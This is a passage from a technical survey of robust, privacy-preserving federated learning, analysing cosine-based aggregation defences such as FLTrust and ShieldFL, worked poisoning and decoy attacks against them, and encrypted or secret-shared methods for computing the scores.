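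Cao and colleagues tested this with a backdoor attack in which 20 of 100 clients multiplied their updates by 100, which left their cosines unchanged. The model's error rose to 94 per cent without rescaling, compared with 5 per cent under the full rule. A version that shrank long updates but left short ones alone had an error of 6 per cent, so most of the protection comes from shrinking long updates.

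Encrypted designs sometimes skip the length calculation because it requires multiplying ciphertexts. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) criticises schemes that check only cosines or inner products, and one that lets clients report their own lengths. If lengths are self-reported, a client could send the update (1, 10) and claim a length of 1. The update's inner product with the reference direction (1, 0) is 1, so the server would compute a cosine of 1 and leave the update at its true length of about 10.

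The server can instead require clients to scale their updates to length 1 before encrypting them, and reject any update whose length is not 1. Chen and colleagues describe this in PBFL, a blockchain scheme that otherwise uses FLTrust's rule. Checking the length suits encryption because the server needs only a sum of squares, while rescaling also requires a square root and a division.

Reducing a client's weight according to its distance is a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues describe FheFL, a scheme that measures each local model's squared distance from the current global model and sets the client's weight to 1 minus its share of the total squared distance. Suppose 99 clients have moved a distance of 1 and an attacker has moved 10. The attacker's squared distance is 100 out of 199, so it still gets about half an honest client's weight. Since its update is ten times as long, it moves the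 global model about five times as far as an honest client's update does.

### Where a root dataset can come from

The server needs clean examples that resemble data it cannot see. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which asked employees to type with its Gboard keyboard. Collecting such examples is harder for a group of hospitals, because their coordinator would need representative patient records. In *FL-Defender*, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022) consider it unrealistic to assume that a server holds examples representing the clients' data.

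The root dataset does not have to match the clients' data perfectly. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Under an attack designed against FLTrust, the model's error was 20 per cent with a balanced root dataset, 27 per cent when 40 per cent of the root examples came from one class, and 68 per cent when 60 per cent did. At 80 per cent, the model was no better than random guessing even without an attack, because the server was discarding or down-weighting honest clients' updates.

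*FLTG* (Wen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) also filters clients by clipped cosine similarity against a clean server dataset, but it selects the reference dynamically and adjusts the weights for non-IID data.

Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust's model is within a bounded distance of the best possible one, however many clients are malicious. But the proof assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution, and that the error function is strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with one lowest point). Neural networks trained on non-IID data satisfy neither condition. The remaining error also shrinks only with the square root of the root dataset's size, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples.

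Encrypted systems pose another difficulty for FLTrust, because the server normally needs to read the current model to train on the root dataset and compute the reference. Chen and colleagues argue that in a federation of organisations only the clients should see the final model, which conflicts with this requirement.

### What an attacker can do when it knows FLTrust's rule

The formula itself shows how much influence an attacker can keep. The figures below are hand calculations, not experimental results.

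Let the reference be (1, 0), and let the attacker send an update of length 1 at an angle *t* from it, which is (cos *t*, sin *t*). Its weight is cos *t*, so its contribution to the weighted sum is

cos *t* · (cos *t*, sin *t*) = (cos² *t*, cos *t* · sin *t*)

The second entry, cos *t* · sin *t*, is the sideways push. It is zero at 0 degrees, where the attacker's update has full weight but no sideways component, and at 90 degrees, where the update points entirely sideways but has no weight. Since cos *t* · sin *t* equals sin(2*t*) / 2, the push reaches its maximum of one half at 45 degrees.

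The server then divides by the total weight, which reduces the push and slightly shifts the attacker's best angle. With the two honest clients from the earlier example, that angle is about 50 degrees, where the attacker moves the global update sideways by 0.22. As the honest clients' total weight grows, the best angle approaches 45 degrees.

No number of attackers can reverse the global update relative to the reference, because every update with a positive weight has a positive component along the reference. But a large group can turn it. Suppose 60 of 100 clients are honest, half sending (0.8, 0.6) and half (0.8, −0.6), and the 40 attackers all send the same update at 45 degrees from the reference. The global update is then (0.77, 0.26), which is 19 degrees from the reference.

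The attack turns the global update further when honest clients match the reference poorly, as they may when data is non-IID. If each honest client had a cosine of 0.2 with the reference and their components perpendicular to it still cancelled out, the attackers would have more than twice the honest clients' total weight and would turn the global update by 42 degrees.

Attackers need to estimate the reference to aim this precisely, for example by training on clean data of their own. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against adaptive attackers who knew the reference and every client's update. These attackers repeatedly adjusted their malicious updates to do the most damage. FLTrust largely withstood the attack, although the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

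Retraining on the root dataset every round should help correct model changes perpendicular to the reference direction that cause errors on ordinary inputs, because those errors affect the next reference. It does little to correct a backdoor, because clean root examples do not contain the trigger.

### Using the previous global update

The server can avoid collecting data by comparing each update with the direction in which the model moved in the previous round. This assumes that honest updates keep roughly the same direction from one round to the next. It also means that attackers who shift one global update can shift the reference for the next round.

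This can build up over several rounds. With the same 60 honest clients, 40 attackers and FLTrust weights, suppose the first reference is (1, 0) and the attackers always send an update 45 degrees from the current reference. By my hand calculation, the global update turns 19 degrees in the first round, and the total turn grows to 34, 47, 60, 71, 80, 88 and 97 degrees over the next seven. By the eighth round, the model is moving against the honest clients' average direction. With a fixed clean reference, the turn would stay at 19 degrees. In real training, honest clients' updates would start to counter the drift as the model got worse, so the drift might slow or stop.

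The first round has no previous update to use as a reference, so the server must either trust that round's clients or get a reference from somewhere else.

*Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, 2023) introduces CosDefense, which uses the global model's parameters as the reference direction instead of the model's last change, and treats a high cosine as a sign of poisoning. It compares only the last layer. Honest updates become less aligned with the existing parameters as training converges. In the paper's test, an attack by 30 per cent of the clients sharply raised the average cosine. The server groups the clients by score and excludes any whose score is much higher than the others'.

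An attacker who knows this rule can simply subtract the part of its last-layer update that lies along the model's parameters. This brings the update's cosine to zero, and the attacker can still use every other direction.

### Using the median or all pairs

Using the coordinate-wise median as the reference limits the effect of extreme values from a minority of clients, but the median can fail when honest clients have very different data. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), which has no direction, even though their average is a usable update.

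Chen and colleagues describe two Paillier-based schemes that use this reference. PEFL, by Liu and colleagues, measures the Pearson correlation *ρ*, which is the cosine after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. The weight is

max(0, ln((1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)) − 0.5)

A client whose correlation is below about 0.24 gets no weight. Above that, the weight rises steeply, from 0.12 at a correlation of 0.3 to 2.44 at 0.9. An attacker who stays close to the median can therefore get 20 times the weight of an honest client with unusual data.

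Lu and colleagues use a related measure, the adjusted cosine. They set negative values to zero and square the result. If the adjusted cosine is treated as an ordinary cosine, squaring reduces the largest sideways push from 0.5 to about 0.38, which occurs at an angle of 35 degrees. But it also reduces the weight of an honest client with a cosine of 0.2 from 0.2 to 0.04.

Comparing all pairs of clients avoids choosing a single reference, but the server still has to decide whether similarity suggests an honest client or an attacker. FLAME treats updates that point away from the main group as suspicious. According to Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, two other defences, FoolsGold and CONTRA, are based on the opposite assumption, that attackers' updates resemble one another more than honest ones do because attackers share a goal. These defences reduce the influence of similar updates, which also penalises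 honest clients with similar data.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's method uses only the last layer. Suppose attackers relabel cats as dogs. During training, the error signal at each output is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Relabelling a cat therefore reverses the sign of the signal at the cat and dog outputs, while the effect on earlier layers is harder to distinguish from ordinary training.

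In one defence, the server computes the cosine between every pair of clients' last-layer gradients. It then reduces each client's list of cosines to the few directions in which the lists vary most, and gives less weight to clients whose reduced lists are far from the centre. The defence is designed for settings where at most 20 per cent of clients are malicious. Comparing only the last layer lets the server process much shorter vectors, but an attacker may be able to poison the other layers undetected.

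### ShieldFL's rule and the decoy problem

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *ShieldFL*, proposed a rule that needs neither clean data nor a median. The server looks for the update most likely to be poisoned and gives more weight to clients that point away from it. As Chen and colleagues set it out, the procedure has four steps:

1. The servers discard any update whose length is not 1.
2. They compare the remaining updates with the previous global update. The one with the lowest cosine becomes the suspected poison, *g*<sub>\*</sub>.
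3. Each client gets the weight 1 − cos(*g<sub>i</sub>*, *g*<sub>\*</sub>).
4. They divide the weights by their total and average the updates.

The weight ranges from 0 for an update that points in the same direction as the suspected poison to 2 for one that points in the opposite direction. Suppose the previous global update was (1, 0) and the clients send (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). The last update has the lowest cosine similarity to the previous global update, so it is the suspected poison and gets weight 0. The two honest updates each get weight 1.8. The weighted average is (0.8, 0), the same as under FLTrust.

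However, attackers can sacrifice one client as a decoy. In the following hand calculation, the previous global update is again (1, 0):

| Client | Update | Cosine with previous update | Cosine with suspected poison | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Decoy | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.8 | 1.8 |

The decoy has the lowest cosine, so it becomes the suspected poison. The attack update points almost directly away from the decoy and gets 1.8 times the honest client's weight. The global update is about (0.29, −0.43), which is slightly more than 90° from the honest update.

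Two of those three clients are malicious, but the same method also works when most clients are honest. Suppose seven honest clients all send (0.8, 0.6), one malicious client sends the decoy and two send the attack. ShieldFL's rule turns the global update 31 degrees away from the honest direction. If the server took a plain average of unit-length updates and all three malicious clients sent (0, −1), the update would turn 25 degrees, so in this case the defence gives the attackers more influence than plain averaging would.

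The rule also marks one client as suspect when all of them are honest. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and the previous global update was (1, 0). The third client has the lowest cosine and gets zero weight, and the first client's weight drops to 0.4 because its update is partly aligned with the third's. The new global update then points 27 degrees away from (1, 0), while the plain average is within 5 degrees of it.

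Qin and colleagues chose FLTrust's rule for their encrypted design because they consider it stronger than ShieldFL's against sophisticated attacks. Their design therefore depends on finding a suitable dataset rather than on trusting earlier rounds.

### Adding memory and suppressing suspiciously good updates

Wu and colleagues found a privacy failure in ShieldFL. When they repaired it, they also changed the weighting rule to resist adaptive attackers, who design their updates to evade the defence. They kept the length check and the search for a suspected poisoned gradient, but added several steps.

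The first addition is a confidence score for each round. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is client *i*'s cosine with the suspected poison, its confidence is

exp(−*c<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ exp(−*c<sub>j</sub>*)

This formula, called softmax, makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1. But it separates clients only weakly, because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the highest confidence in a round is at most e², or about 7.4, times the lowest. Even an exact copy of the suspected poison keeps some weight, whereas ShieldFL gives it none. When all the cosines lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the highest confidence under either rule is at most about 1.2 times the lowest, which is close to plain averaging.

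Wu and colleagues weight each client by its confidence multiplied by a long-term credit score. Each round, the server updates the credit to *α* times the client's old credit plus 1 − *α* times the client's latest confidence, with *α* between 0.7 and 0.95. If two clients start with equal credit, their credits can also differ by a factor approaching e². Their weights can therefore differ by a factor of up to about e⁴, or 55, before any penalties.

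The value of *α* determines how long a good reputation lasts. After ten rounds, 60 per cent of a client's earlier credit remains if *α* is 0.95, but only 3 per cent if it is 0.7. A high value keeps one noisy round from ruining an honest client's reputation, but it also lets an attacker build up credit by behaving well and then use it.

The server weights all clients equally early in training, then gradually shifts to weights based on trust, so that it doesn't rely on trust scores with little history. But the first global updates also serve as references for later rounds, and with equal weights each attacker influences them as much as an honest client does.

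The server can also exclude clients whose weight falls below a threshold, for which Wu and colleagues give 0.05 as an example. If the weights add up to 1, at most 20 clients can reach that threshold. With 21 equally weighted clients, each would have a weight of about 0.048, and the server would exclude them all. A system with more than 20 clients needs a threshold that depends on their number, such as a fixed fraction of the average weight.

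The last addition, outlier suppression, removes clients with unusually high confidence. An attacker can add a small harmful change to the average of the honest updates, and the result may be closer to the average direction than any honest update. For example, the average of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) points along (1, 0), and each honest update has a cosine of 0.8 with it. A malicious update in the direction (1, 0.3) has a cosine of 0.96. Removing clients with very high confidence can catch such an update, but it can also remove an honest client whose data is the most representative.

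Outlier suppression may also help against a decoy. In the earlier example, the new confidence formula gives the attack about 2.2 times the honest client's score. If the attackers repeated the attack for long enough, credit would raise the combined ratio to about 5. A gap that large might trigger suppression. The attackers could respond by choosing a less extreme angle and accepting a smaller advantage.

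The treatment of excluded clients is less convincing. A client that fails the length check loses credit. But when outlier suppression removes a client, Wu and colleagues multiply its credit by a factor greater than 1, so that it stands out again and the server is more likely to catch it next time. If that factor were 1.5, three removals would multiply the client's credit by about 3.4, ignoring the smoothing between rounds. An attacker could provoke a few removals to gain credit, then send a milder poisoned update that passes the filter.

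Wu and colleagues' convergence analysis leaves an error term proportional to the share of Byzantine clients, so it does not show that the attackers' influence disappears. They also acknowledge that their design does not fully address backdoors whose triggers change during training.

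## Computing a cosine on ciphertexts

A weighting rule based on direction needs the length of each client's update and the update's inner product with the reference. If both vectors have length 1, the inner product is the cosine. Many encrypted designs therefore require clients to scale their updates to length 1. The servers then multiply matching entries, add up the products, and check that each update does have length 1.

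### From an update to a weight

Wu and colleagues describe a complete round of this kind. A trusted key centre publishes one encryption key and splits the secret key between the two servers, and again between the first server and each client. A round then has seven steps:

| Step | Who does what | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normalise | The client divides its update by the update's length | The client sees its own update |
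| 2. Encrypt | The client encrypts the result and sends it to the first server | The first server sees only ciphertexts |
| 3. Check the length | The first server squares the entries under encryption and masks them; the second finishes decrypting and adds them up; the first removes the masks from the total | The first server sees the squared length, the second only masked numbers |
| 4. Compute the cosine | The servers do the same with the products of the update's entries and the reference's | The first server sees the cosine, the second only masked numbers |
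| 5. Choose a weight | The first server applies the weighting rule | The first server sees every cosine and weight |
| 6. Combine | The first server multiplies each encrypted update by its weight and adds the results | The first server sees only ciphertexts |
| 7. Decrypt | The first server partly decrypts the total, and each client finishes the job | Each client sees the global update |

Step 4 is easier when the first server has the unencrypted reference, because it then multiplies ciphertexts only by known numbers. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) uses this method to search unencrypted documents with an encrypted query, and notes that it needs fewer successive multiplications and adds less noise than multiplying two ciphertexts. In ShieldFL and in Wu and colleagues' scheme, the references stay encrypted, so the servers have to multiply two encrypted values.

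### Multiplying two secrets with Paillier

Paillier can't multiply two encrypted numbers, but two servers that do not collude can compute the product together. Suppose the first server holds encryptions of the vectors *a* and *b*, and the second holds the secret key.

1. The first server picks two random vectors, *r* and *q*. Under encryption, it adds *r* to *a* and *q* to *b*, and sends the results to the second server.
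2. The second server decrypts them and sees only *a* + *r* and *b* + *q*. It computes the inner product of these two vectors, encrypts it and sends it back.
3. The first server removes the masks' contribution from the encrypted result.

The last step works because the masked product expands into four terms:

(*a* + *r*) · (*b* + *q*) = *a* · *b* + *q* · *a* + *r* · *b* + *r* · *q*

The first server needs only *a* · *b*. It has *r* and *q*, along with encryptions of the entries of *a* and *b*. It raises the ciphertext of each entry of *a* to the power of the matching entry of *q* and multiplies the results to get an encryption of *q* · *a*. It gets an encryption of *r* · *b* in the same way and encrypts *r* · *q* directly. Subtracting all three leaves an encryption of *a* · *b*.

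If *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1) have masks *r* = (1, 1) and *q* = (2, 3), the second server sees (2, 1) and (2, 4), whose inner product is 8. The terms to remove are *q* · *a* = 2, *r* · *b* = 1 and *r* · *q* = 5, which add to 8. Subtracting them leaves 0, the correct inner product because *a* and *b* are at right angles.

The scaling that Paillier requires also scales the inner product. If clients multiply their entries by 1,000 and round, the inner product is a million times too large, so a cosine of 0.6 appears as 600,000. Whoever decrypts the result divides it by a million.

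This method is older than encrypted federated learning. *Lightweight and Secure Two-Party Range Queries over Outsourced Encrypted Databases* (2014) describes it for database searches, and *Secure Multilayer Perceptron Based On Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) for neural networks. In *When Crowdsensing Meets Federated Learning* (2021), the two parties share the decryption, so the first partly decrypts the masked values before sending them. *PADER* (2026) uses the same identity with Paillier for a recommendation system.

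ShieldFL masks both updates with the same random vector, and Wu and colleagues show that this leaks the differences between updates. ShieldFL could have fixed the leak without giving up Paillier by using two different masks. Wu and colleagues argue that different masks would make the cosine wrong, but by the identity above, it is correct as long as the first server subtracts the extra terms. Without that subtraction, even a shared mask gives the wrong cosine. With *r* = (1, 1) on both vectors in the example, the second server would see (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8 instead of 0. A shared mask does save some work, since the first server can add *a* and *b* before multiplying by *r*.

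### Adding up the slots in CKKS

A CKKS ciphertext holds a row of numbers in separate slots, and multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies them slot by slot. For (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), the result is (5, 12, 21, 32). The inner product is the total, 70, but the four numbers are in different slots of one ciphertext, and CKKS can only add numbers in matching slots. The server therefore makes a rotated copy, adds it to the original, and repeats:

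- Rotating (5, 12, 21, 32) by two places gives (21, 32, 5, 12). Adding the two gives (26, 44, 26, 44).
- Rotating that by one place gives (44, 26, 44, 26). Adding again gives (70, 70, 70, 70).

Each round doubles the number of products summed in each slot, so adding up *N* slots takes log<sub>2</sub> *N* rotations, or 12 for 4,096 slots.

An update of 101,770 parameters fills 25 such ciphertexts. The server can multiply each one by the matching part of the reference and add the 25 products before rotating, so it needs only 12 rotations per client, however large the model is.

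Multiplying and rotating are slow, and much of the work in both is converting the result back to a pair of polynomials that the secret key can decrypt. A CKKS ciphertext is such a pair, (*c*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>), and decryption computes *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> · *s*, where *s* is the secret key. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds a term with *s*², and rotating one produces a ciphertext that can only be decrypted with a rearranged version of *s*. The server does each conversion with a special public key.

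### Letting the second server do the adding

Wu and colleagues avoid rotations by moving the addition to the second server. The first server multiplies the two ciphertexts slot by slot, adds a random number to every slot, and partly decrypts the result. The second server finishes decrypting, adds up the masked slots as ordinary numbers, and returns the total. The first server then subtracts the sum of its random numbers.

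With the products (5, 12, 21, 32) and the masks (10, −4, 7, 100), the second server sees (15, 8, 28, 132) and returns their sum, 183. The masks add up to 113, so the first server gets 183 − 113 = 70.

Joint decryption is simple because the two key shares add up to the secret key, *s* = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>, so *c*<sub>1</sub> · *s*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> · *s*<sub>2</sub> add up to *c*<sub>1</sub> · *s*. Each server computes its own product and adds a little noise, and adding both results to *c*<sub>0</sub> gives the plaintext. The whole comparison takes two messages between the servers, while ShieldFL's takes four.

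There is a mistake in the scheme as published, however. The encoding step puts two real numbers in each slot, as the two parts of a complex number. Slot-by-slot multiplication then mixes them. For (1, 2) and (3, 4), the inner product should be 11, but

(1 + 2*i*)(3 + 4*i*) = −5 + 10*i*

and adding the two parts gives 5. The length check fails in the same way. An honest client with the update (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, would get a squared length of 0.68, and the server would reject it. Putting one real number in each slot solves the problem but halves the capacity. Alternatively, the server can flip the sign of the imaginary part of one vector before multiplying. That gives (1 + 2*i*)(3 − 4*i*) = 11 + 2*i*, and the second server adds up only the real parts. Wu and colleagues' software may already do one of these, since it could hardly have worked otherwise.

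The length check also needs a tolerance. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, the first server accepts an update only if its squared length equals 1. CKKS results are approximate, so an exact test would reject nearly every honest client. Rounding causes the same problem under Paillier. If clients round to three decimal places, a unit vector with two equal positive components becomes (0.707, 0.707), which has a squared length of about 0.9997.

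These errors add up over long vectors. Rounding 101,770 entries to three decimals adds about 0.0085 to the squared length on average, so the tolerance would have to be larger than that. A tolerance of 0.01 is still safe, because an attacker's update could be at most half a per cent too long. Finer rounding allows a much tighter tolerance.

### Putting the inner product in one coefficient

The calculation that gave 11 + 2*i* is the smallest case of a method that Chen and colleagues use in AegisFL. They write the entries of an update directly into the coefficients of a polynomial instead of using slots. CKKS multiplies polynomials under the rule that *X<sup>N</sup>* equals −1, where *N* is the number of coefficients. When *N* = 2, this is the rule *i*² = −1 with *X* in place of *i*.

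Each client encodes its vector twice, once forwards and once backwards with most of the signs flipped:

forward(*a*) = *a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*X* + … + *a*<sub>*N*−1</sub>*X*<sup>*N*−1</sup>

backward(*b*) = *b*<sub>0</sub> − *b*<sub>*N*−1</sub>*X* − … − *b*<sub>1</sub>*X*<sup>*N*−1</sup>

When the server multiplies the two, the term *a<sub>i</sub>X<sup>i</sup>* meets −*b<sub>i</sub>X*<sup>*N*−*i*</sup>. Their product is −*a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>X<sup>N</sup>*, which equals *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>*. So every product that belongs in the inner product lands in the constant term, and all the others land elsewhere. For *a* = (1, 2) and *b* = (3, 4):

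(1 + 2*X*)(3 − 4*X*) = 3 + 2*X* − 8*X*² = 11 + 2*X*

The constant term is 11 = 1 · 3 + 2 · 4. The server needs one multiplication per pair of ciphertexts and no rotations. Multiplying a vector's forward version by its backward version gives its squared length, so clients do not have to normalise. Multiplying the forward version by the backward version of (1, 1, …, 1) gives the sum of the vector's entries, which the servers use to compute the mean.

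The other coefficients also contain information about the two vectors. For example, the 2 in front of *X* is 2 · 3 − 1 · 4. To keep this information from the second server, the first server sends only the constant term of *c*<sub>0</sub>, along with all of *c*<sub>1</sub>. The second server can then decrypt only the inner product, and the message shrinks from 2*N* numbers to *N* + 1.

Encoding everything twice takes about as many ciphertexts as ordinary CKKS, because a ciphertext with *N* coefficients has only *N*/2 ordinary slots. With *N* = 8,192, a model of 101,770 parameters takes 13 ciphertexts for each version, or 26 in total, while ordinary CKKS takes 25. Chen and colleagues report that inner products became about 24 times faster. However, their ordinary CKKS baseline's running time grows in proportion to the number of ciphertexts, which suggests that it rotated each one separately.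 Adding the products before rotating would have narrowed the gap.

Two encodings also let a dishonest client cheat by putting an innocent vector in one and a poisoned vector in the other. To catch this, the first server picks a random vector and computes its inner product with each encrypted vector, and the second server decrypts the two results. If they differ by more than a small threshold, which allows for CKKS noise, the servers drop the client. For example, if a client encodes (1, 2) forwards and (3, 4) backwards, and the random vector is (5, −1), the results are 3 and 11, so the client fails. The client can't choose two different vectors to give matching results because it doesn't know the random vector in advance.

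### Encrypting only the masks

Qin and colleagues replace most of the encryption with random masks. Each client gives the second server a short random seed, from which the client and that server both generate a mask *r*. The client then adds *r* to its update *g* and sends *g* + *r* to the first server. Neither server can recover *g* alone, and the client does nothing harder than addition. The second server also holds the root dataset and trains on it to produce the reference *g*<sub>0</sub>.

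Suppose *g* = (3, 4), *r* = (1, 2) and *g*<sub>0</sub> = (1, 0). The servers can compute the inner product without encryption. The first server computes (*g* + *r*) · *g*<sub>0</sub> = (4, 6) · (1, 0) = 4, and the second computes *r* · *g*<sub>0</sub> = (1, 2) · (1, 0) = 1. The difference, 3, is *g* · *g*<sub>0</sub>.

The length is harder because it involves *g* twice. Qin and colleagues use the identity

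‖*g*‖² = ‖*g* + *r*‖² + ‖*r*‖² − 2(*g* + *r*) · *r*

The first server can compute the first term and the second server the next. The last term requires both *g* + *r*, which only the first server knows, and *r*, which only the second server knows. The second server therefore encrypts the entries of *r* with Paillier and sends them to the first server, which multiplies each by the matching entry of *g* + *r*, adds up the results and returns the encrypted total. In the example, the second server decrypts this total to get 4 · 1 + 6 · 2 = 16 and computes the squared length of the update as 52 + 5 − 2 · 16 = 25. The update therefore has length 5 and a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6.

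The masks do not depend on the training data, so the second server can encrypt them all before training starts. But a model with 11.2 million parameters still needs 11.2 million ciphertexts per client per round. Qin and colleagues reduce this number with a random projection. The first server generates a random matrix *R* with *k* rows and one column per parameter, and shares it with the second server. Multiplying a vector by *R* shortens it to *k* entries. Since *R*(*g* + *r*) = *Rg* + *Rr*, the servers can compress the masked update and the mask separately and run the same length calculation on the short vectors. For the largest model, Qin and colleagues kept one dimension in 10,000, which leaves about 1,120 ciphertexts.

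The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections, guarantees that this roughly preserves lengths. For any one vector, the compressed squared length is within a factor of 1 ± *ε* of the true one with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided that

*k* ≥ (4 + 2 ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

For *ε* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.01, 331 dimensions are enough, whether the model has a thousand parameters or a billion. With 1,120 dimensions, *ε* falls to about 0.11.

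Only the length calculation uses the compressed vectors. The inner product and the final average use the full ones, so the only error in the cosine comes from the length. With *ε* = 0.2, a true cosine of 0.5 comes out between 0.46 and 0.56. (Qin and colleagues' printed bound swaps the upper and lower limits for positive cosines.) More importantly, the error can't change the cosine's sign, so an update that points against the reference still gets a negative cosine, and FLTrust's rule still gives it no weight.

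### Projecting every model before comparing

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) projects the vectors to speed up rules that compare all pairs of clients, such as FLAME. It uses secret sharing instead of homomorphic encryption. Each client splits its model into two random-looking vectors that add up to the original, and sends one to each server. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages for every multiplication.

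The projection matrix contains only 1 and −1, so projecting a model takes only additions and subtractions. Suppose a client splits (1, 2, 3, 4) into (10, −3, 5, 0) and (−9, 5, −2, 4), and one column of the matrix is (1, −1, 1, −1). The first server computes 10 + 3 + 5 − 0 = 18, and the second computes −9 − 5 − 2 − 4 = −20. These are shares of −2, which equals 1 − 2 + 3 − 4. The servers generate the same matrix from a common seed, so the only messages the projection requires are those to agree on the seed and *k*. They then do the resource-intensive multiplications on the short vectors.

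For *n* clients, Zhang and colleagues set the number of dimensions to at least

*k* = (4 + 2*η*) / (*ε*² − *ε*³) · ln *n*

where *η* controls how reliable the guarantee is. They use *ε* = 0.1 and *η* = 1 and report 1,599 dimensions for ten clients. The formula gives that number for *n* = 11, so they apparently counted the global model as well.

The projection now affects the inner product as well as the lengths. If the true cosine is *c* and is at least *ε*, the measured cosine *c′* satisfies

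(*c* − *ε*) / (1 + *ε*) ≤ *c′* ≤ (*c* + *ε*) / (1 − *ε*)

With *ε* = 0.1, a true cosine of 0.5 can come out anywhere from 0.36 to 0.67. Near zero the sign can change, so a true cosine of −0.05 might look slightly positive. For any one pair of clients, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4/*n*<sup>1.5</sup>, which is only 87 per cent for ten clients. The theorem is pessimistic, though, because the typical error of a random projection is about 1/√*k*, or 0.025 here, so an error of 0.1 should be very rare.

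The projection caused little loss of accuracy in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests without attackers. The largest drop was for FLAME on CIFAR-10, from 77.9 to 75.4 per cent. Raising *k* to 3,084 brought accuracy back up to 76.9 per cent.

### What an attacker could hide

A projection from millions of dimensions to about a thousand maps many different vectors to the same point. Suppose the projection adds up three entries, and the reference is (1, 0, 0). An attacker sends (1, 5, −5), which projects to 1, like the reference, because the 5 and −5 cancel. In Qin and colleagues' scheme, the servers would compute an inner product of 1, a length of 1 and a cosine of 1. They would give the update full weight and no rescaling, although its true length is about 7.1 and its true cosine is 0.14. Both papers average the full vectors after filtering, so the 5 and −5 would enter the global model intact.

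This attack requires knowing the projection. If the attacker chooses an update without knowing it, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma applies, and a large hidden component will almost certainly show up in the compressed length. Random projection is safer in this respect than comparing only the last layer of the model, because every attacker then knows which entries the server ignores. The protection depends on keeping the matrix secret until the clients have sent their updates.

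Qin and colleagues don't send the matrix to the clients, but the servers use the same one throughout training. They also assume that one server may collude with curious clients, and that a curious client may be malicious as well. A server that gave such a client the matrix would break the defence, because the client could then find updates like (1, 5, −5) with simple algebra. Drawing a new matrix in each round, after the updates arrive, would prevent this, but the second server could then no longer compress and encrypt its masks before training, and being able to do so is a large part of the design's appeal.

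Zhang and colleagues' servers agree on a new seed in every round, after they have received the models, which stops an attacker from deliberately exploiting the projection. The servers also limit the damage from malicious models that pass the filter by mistake. If an accepted update is longer than the median, they clip it to the length of the shortest update in the round. With lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for instance, the last two would both shrink to 1. But the servers measure these lengths after the projection too, so the clipping would miss any component that the projection hides.

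Neither paper tests an attack on the projection. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attackers know the aggregation rule and all the honest models, and try to push the average as far as possible or to stay just under the clipping limit. Qin and colleagues use standard attacks such as reversing or enlarging an update. The good results in both papers therefore suggest that projection rarely causes filtering errors by chance, but they don't show whether it is secure against an attacker who learns the matrix.

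### Turning the score into a weight

Under encryption, FLTrust's max(0, cos) requires an approximate sign function:

max(0, *x*) = *x* · (1 + sgn(*x*)) / 2

Approximating the sign function with few multiplications distorts the clients' weights. After three applications of (3*x* − *x*³) / 2, the sign of 0.1 comes out as about 0.33 instead of 1. An honest client with a cosine of 0.1 then gets a weight of 0.066 instead of 0.1, and an attacker with a cosine of −0.1 gets −0.034 instead of 0. When data is non-IID, many honest clients have cosines close to zero, where the approximation is worst, so an accurate rule needs a much longer chain of multiplications. The server must also divide each weight by the total, which requires another approximation.

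Most designs decrypt the score, so that clipping, softmax and division take a few ordinary operations per client instead of computation on ciphertexts. Wu and colleagues' first server sees every cosine, and Qin and colleagues' second server sees every cosine and length. In Chen and colleagues' system, the second server decrypts the inner products, lengths and means, and the first uses them to calculate the weights.

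The updates can stay encrypted because the server only has to multiply them by known weights. This is also why Chen and colleagues' system needs only two levels of multiplication. Applying the weights uses one level and produces the encrypted reference for the next round. Comparing that reference with the clients' new models uses the other. The clients encrypt their new models afresh each round, so the number of levels does not grow.

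Zhang and colleagues compare the distances without decrypting them. Their servers convert the shared numbers into shared bits, which efficient protocols can use to find the larger of two values. The servers reveal which clients passed the filter and how much to shrink each accepted update. But every comparison again requires messages between the servers, and the design depends on secret sharing, so it doesn't provide an efficient way to compute max(0, *x*) in CKKS.

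## Who holds the keys and what the check reveals

An encrypted update stays private only while nobody who has the ciphertext can also use the secret key. But a server that weights clients by cosine similarity needs somebody to decrypt the scores in every round. A design's safety therefore depends on who holds the key and what they see while using it. Several published designs had plausible key holders but still exposed every client's update because their masks were too easy to remove.

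### Who can decrypt

| Key arrangement | Who can read other clients' updates | Cosine check |
|---|---|---|
| All clients share one key | The server with any one client | Only if a client decrypts the scores |
| A second server holds the key | The two servers together | Yes |
| Two servers each hold a share | The two servers together, and in some versions the first server with any one client | Yes |
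| Every client holds a share | Nobody, unless all the share holders help | Yes with CKKS, but every client has to help decrypt every score |
| Functional encryption | Usually whoever issues the keys | Yes, because a special key yields the score |

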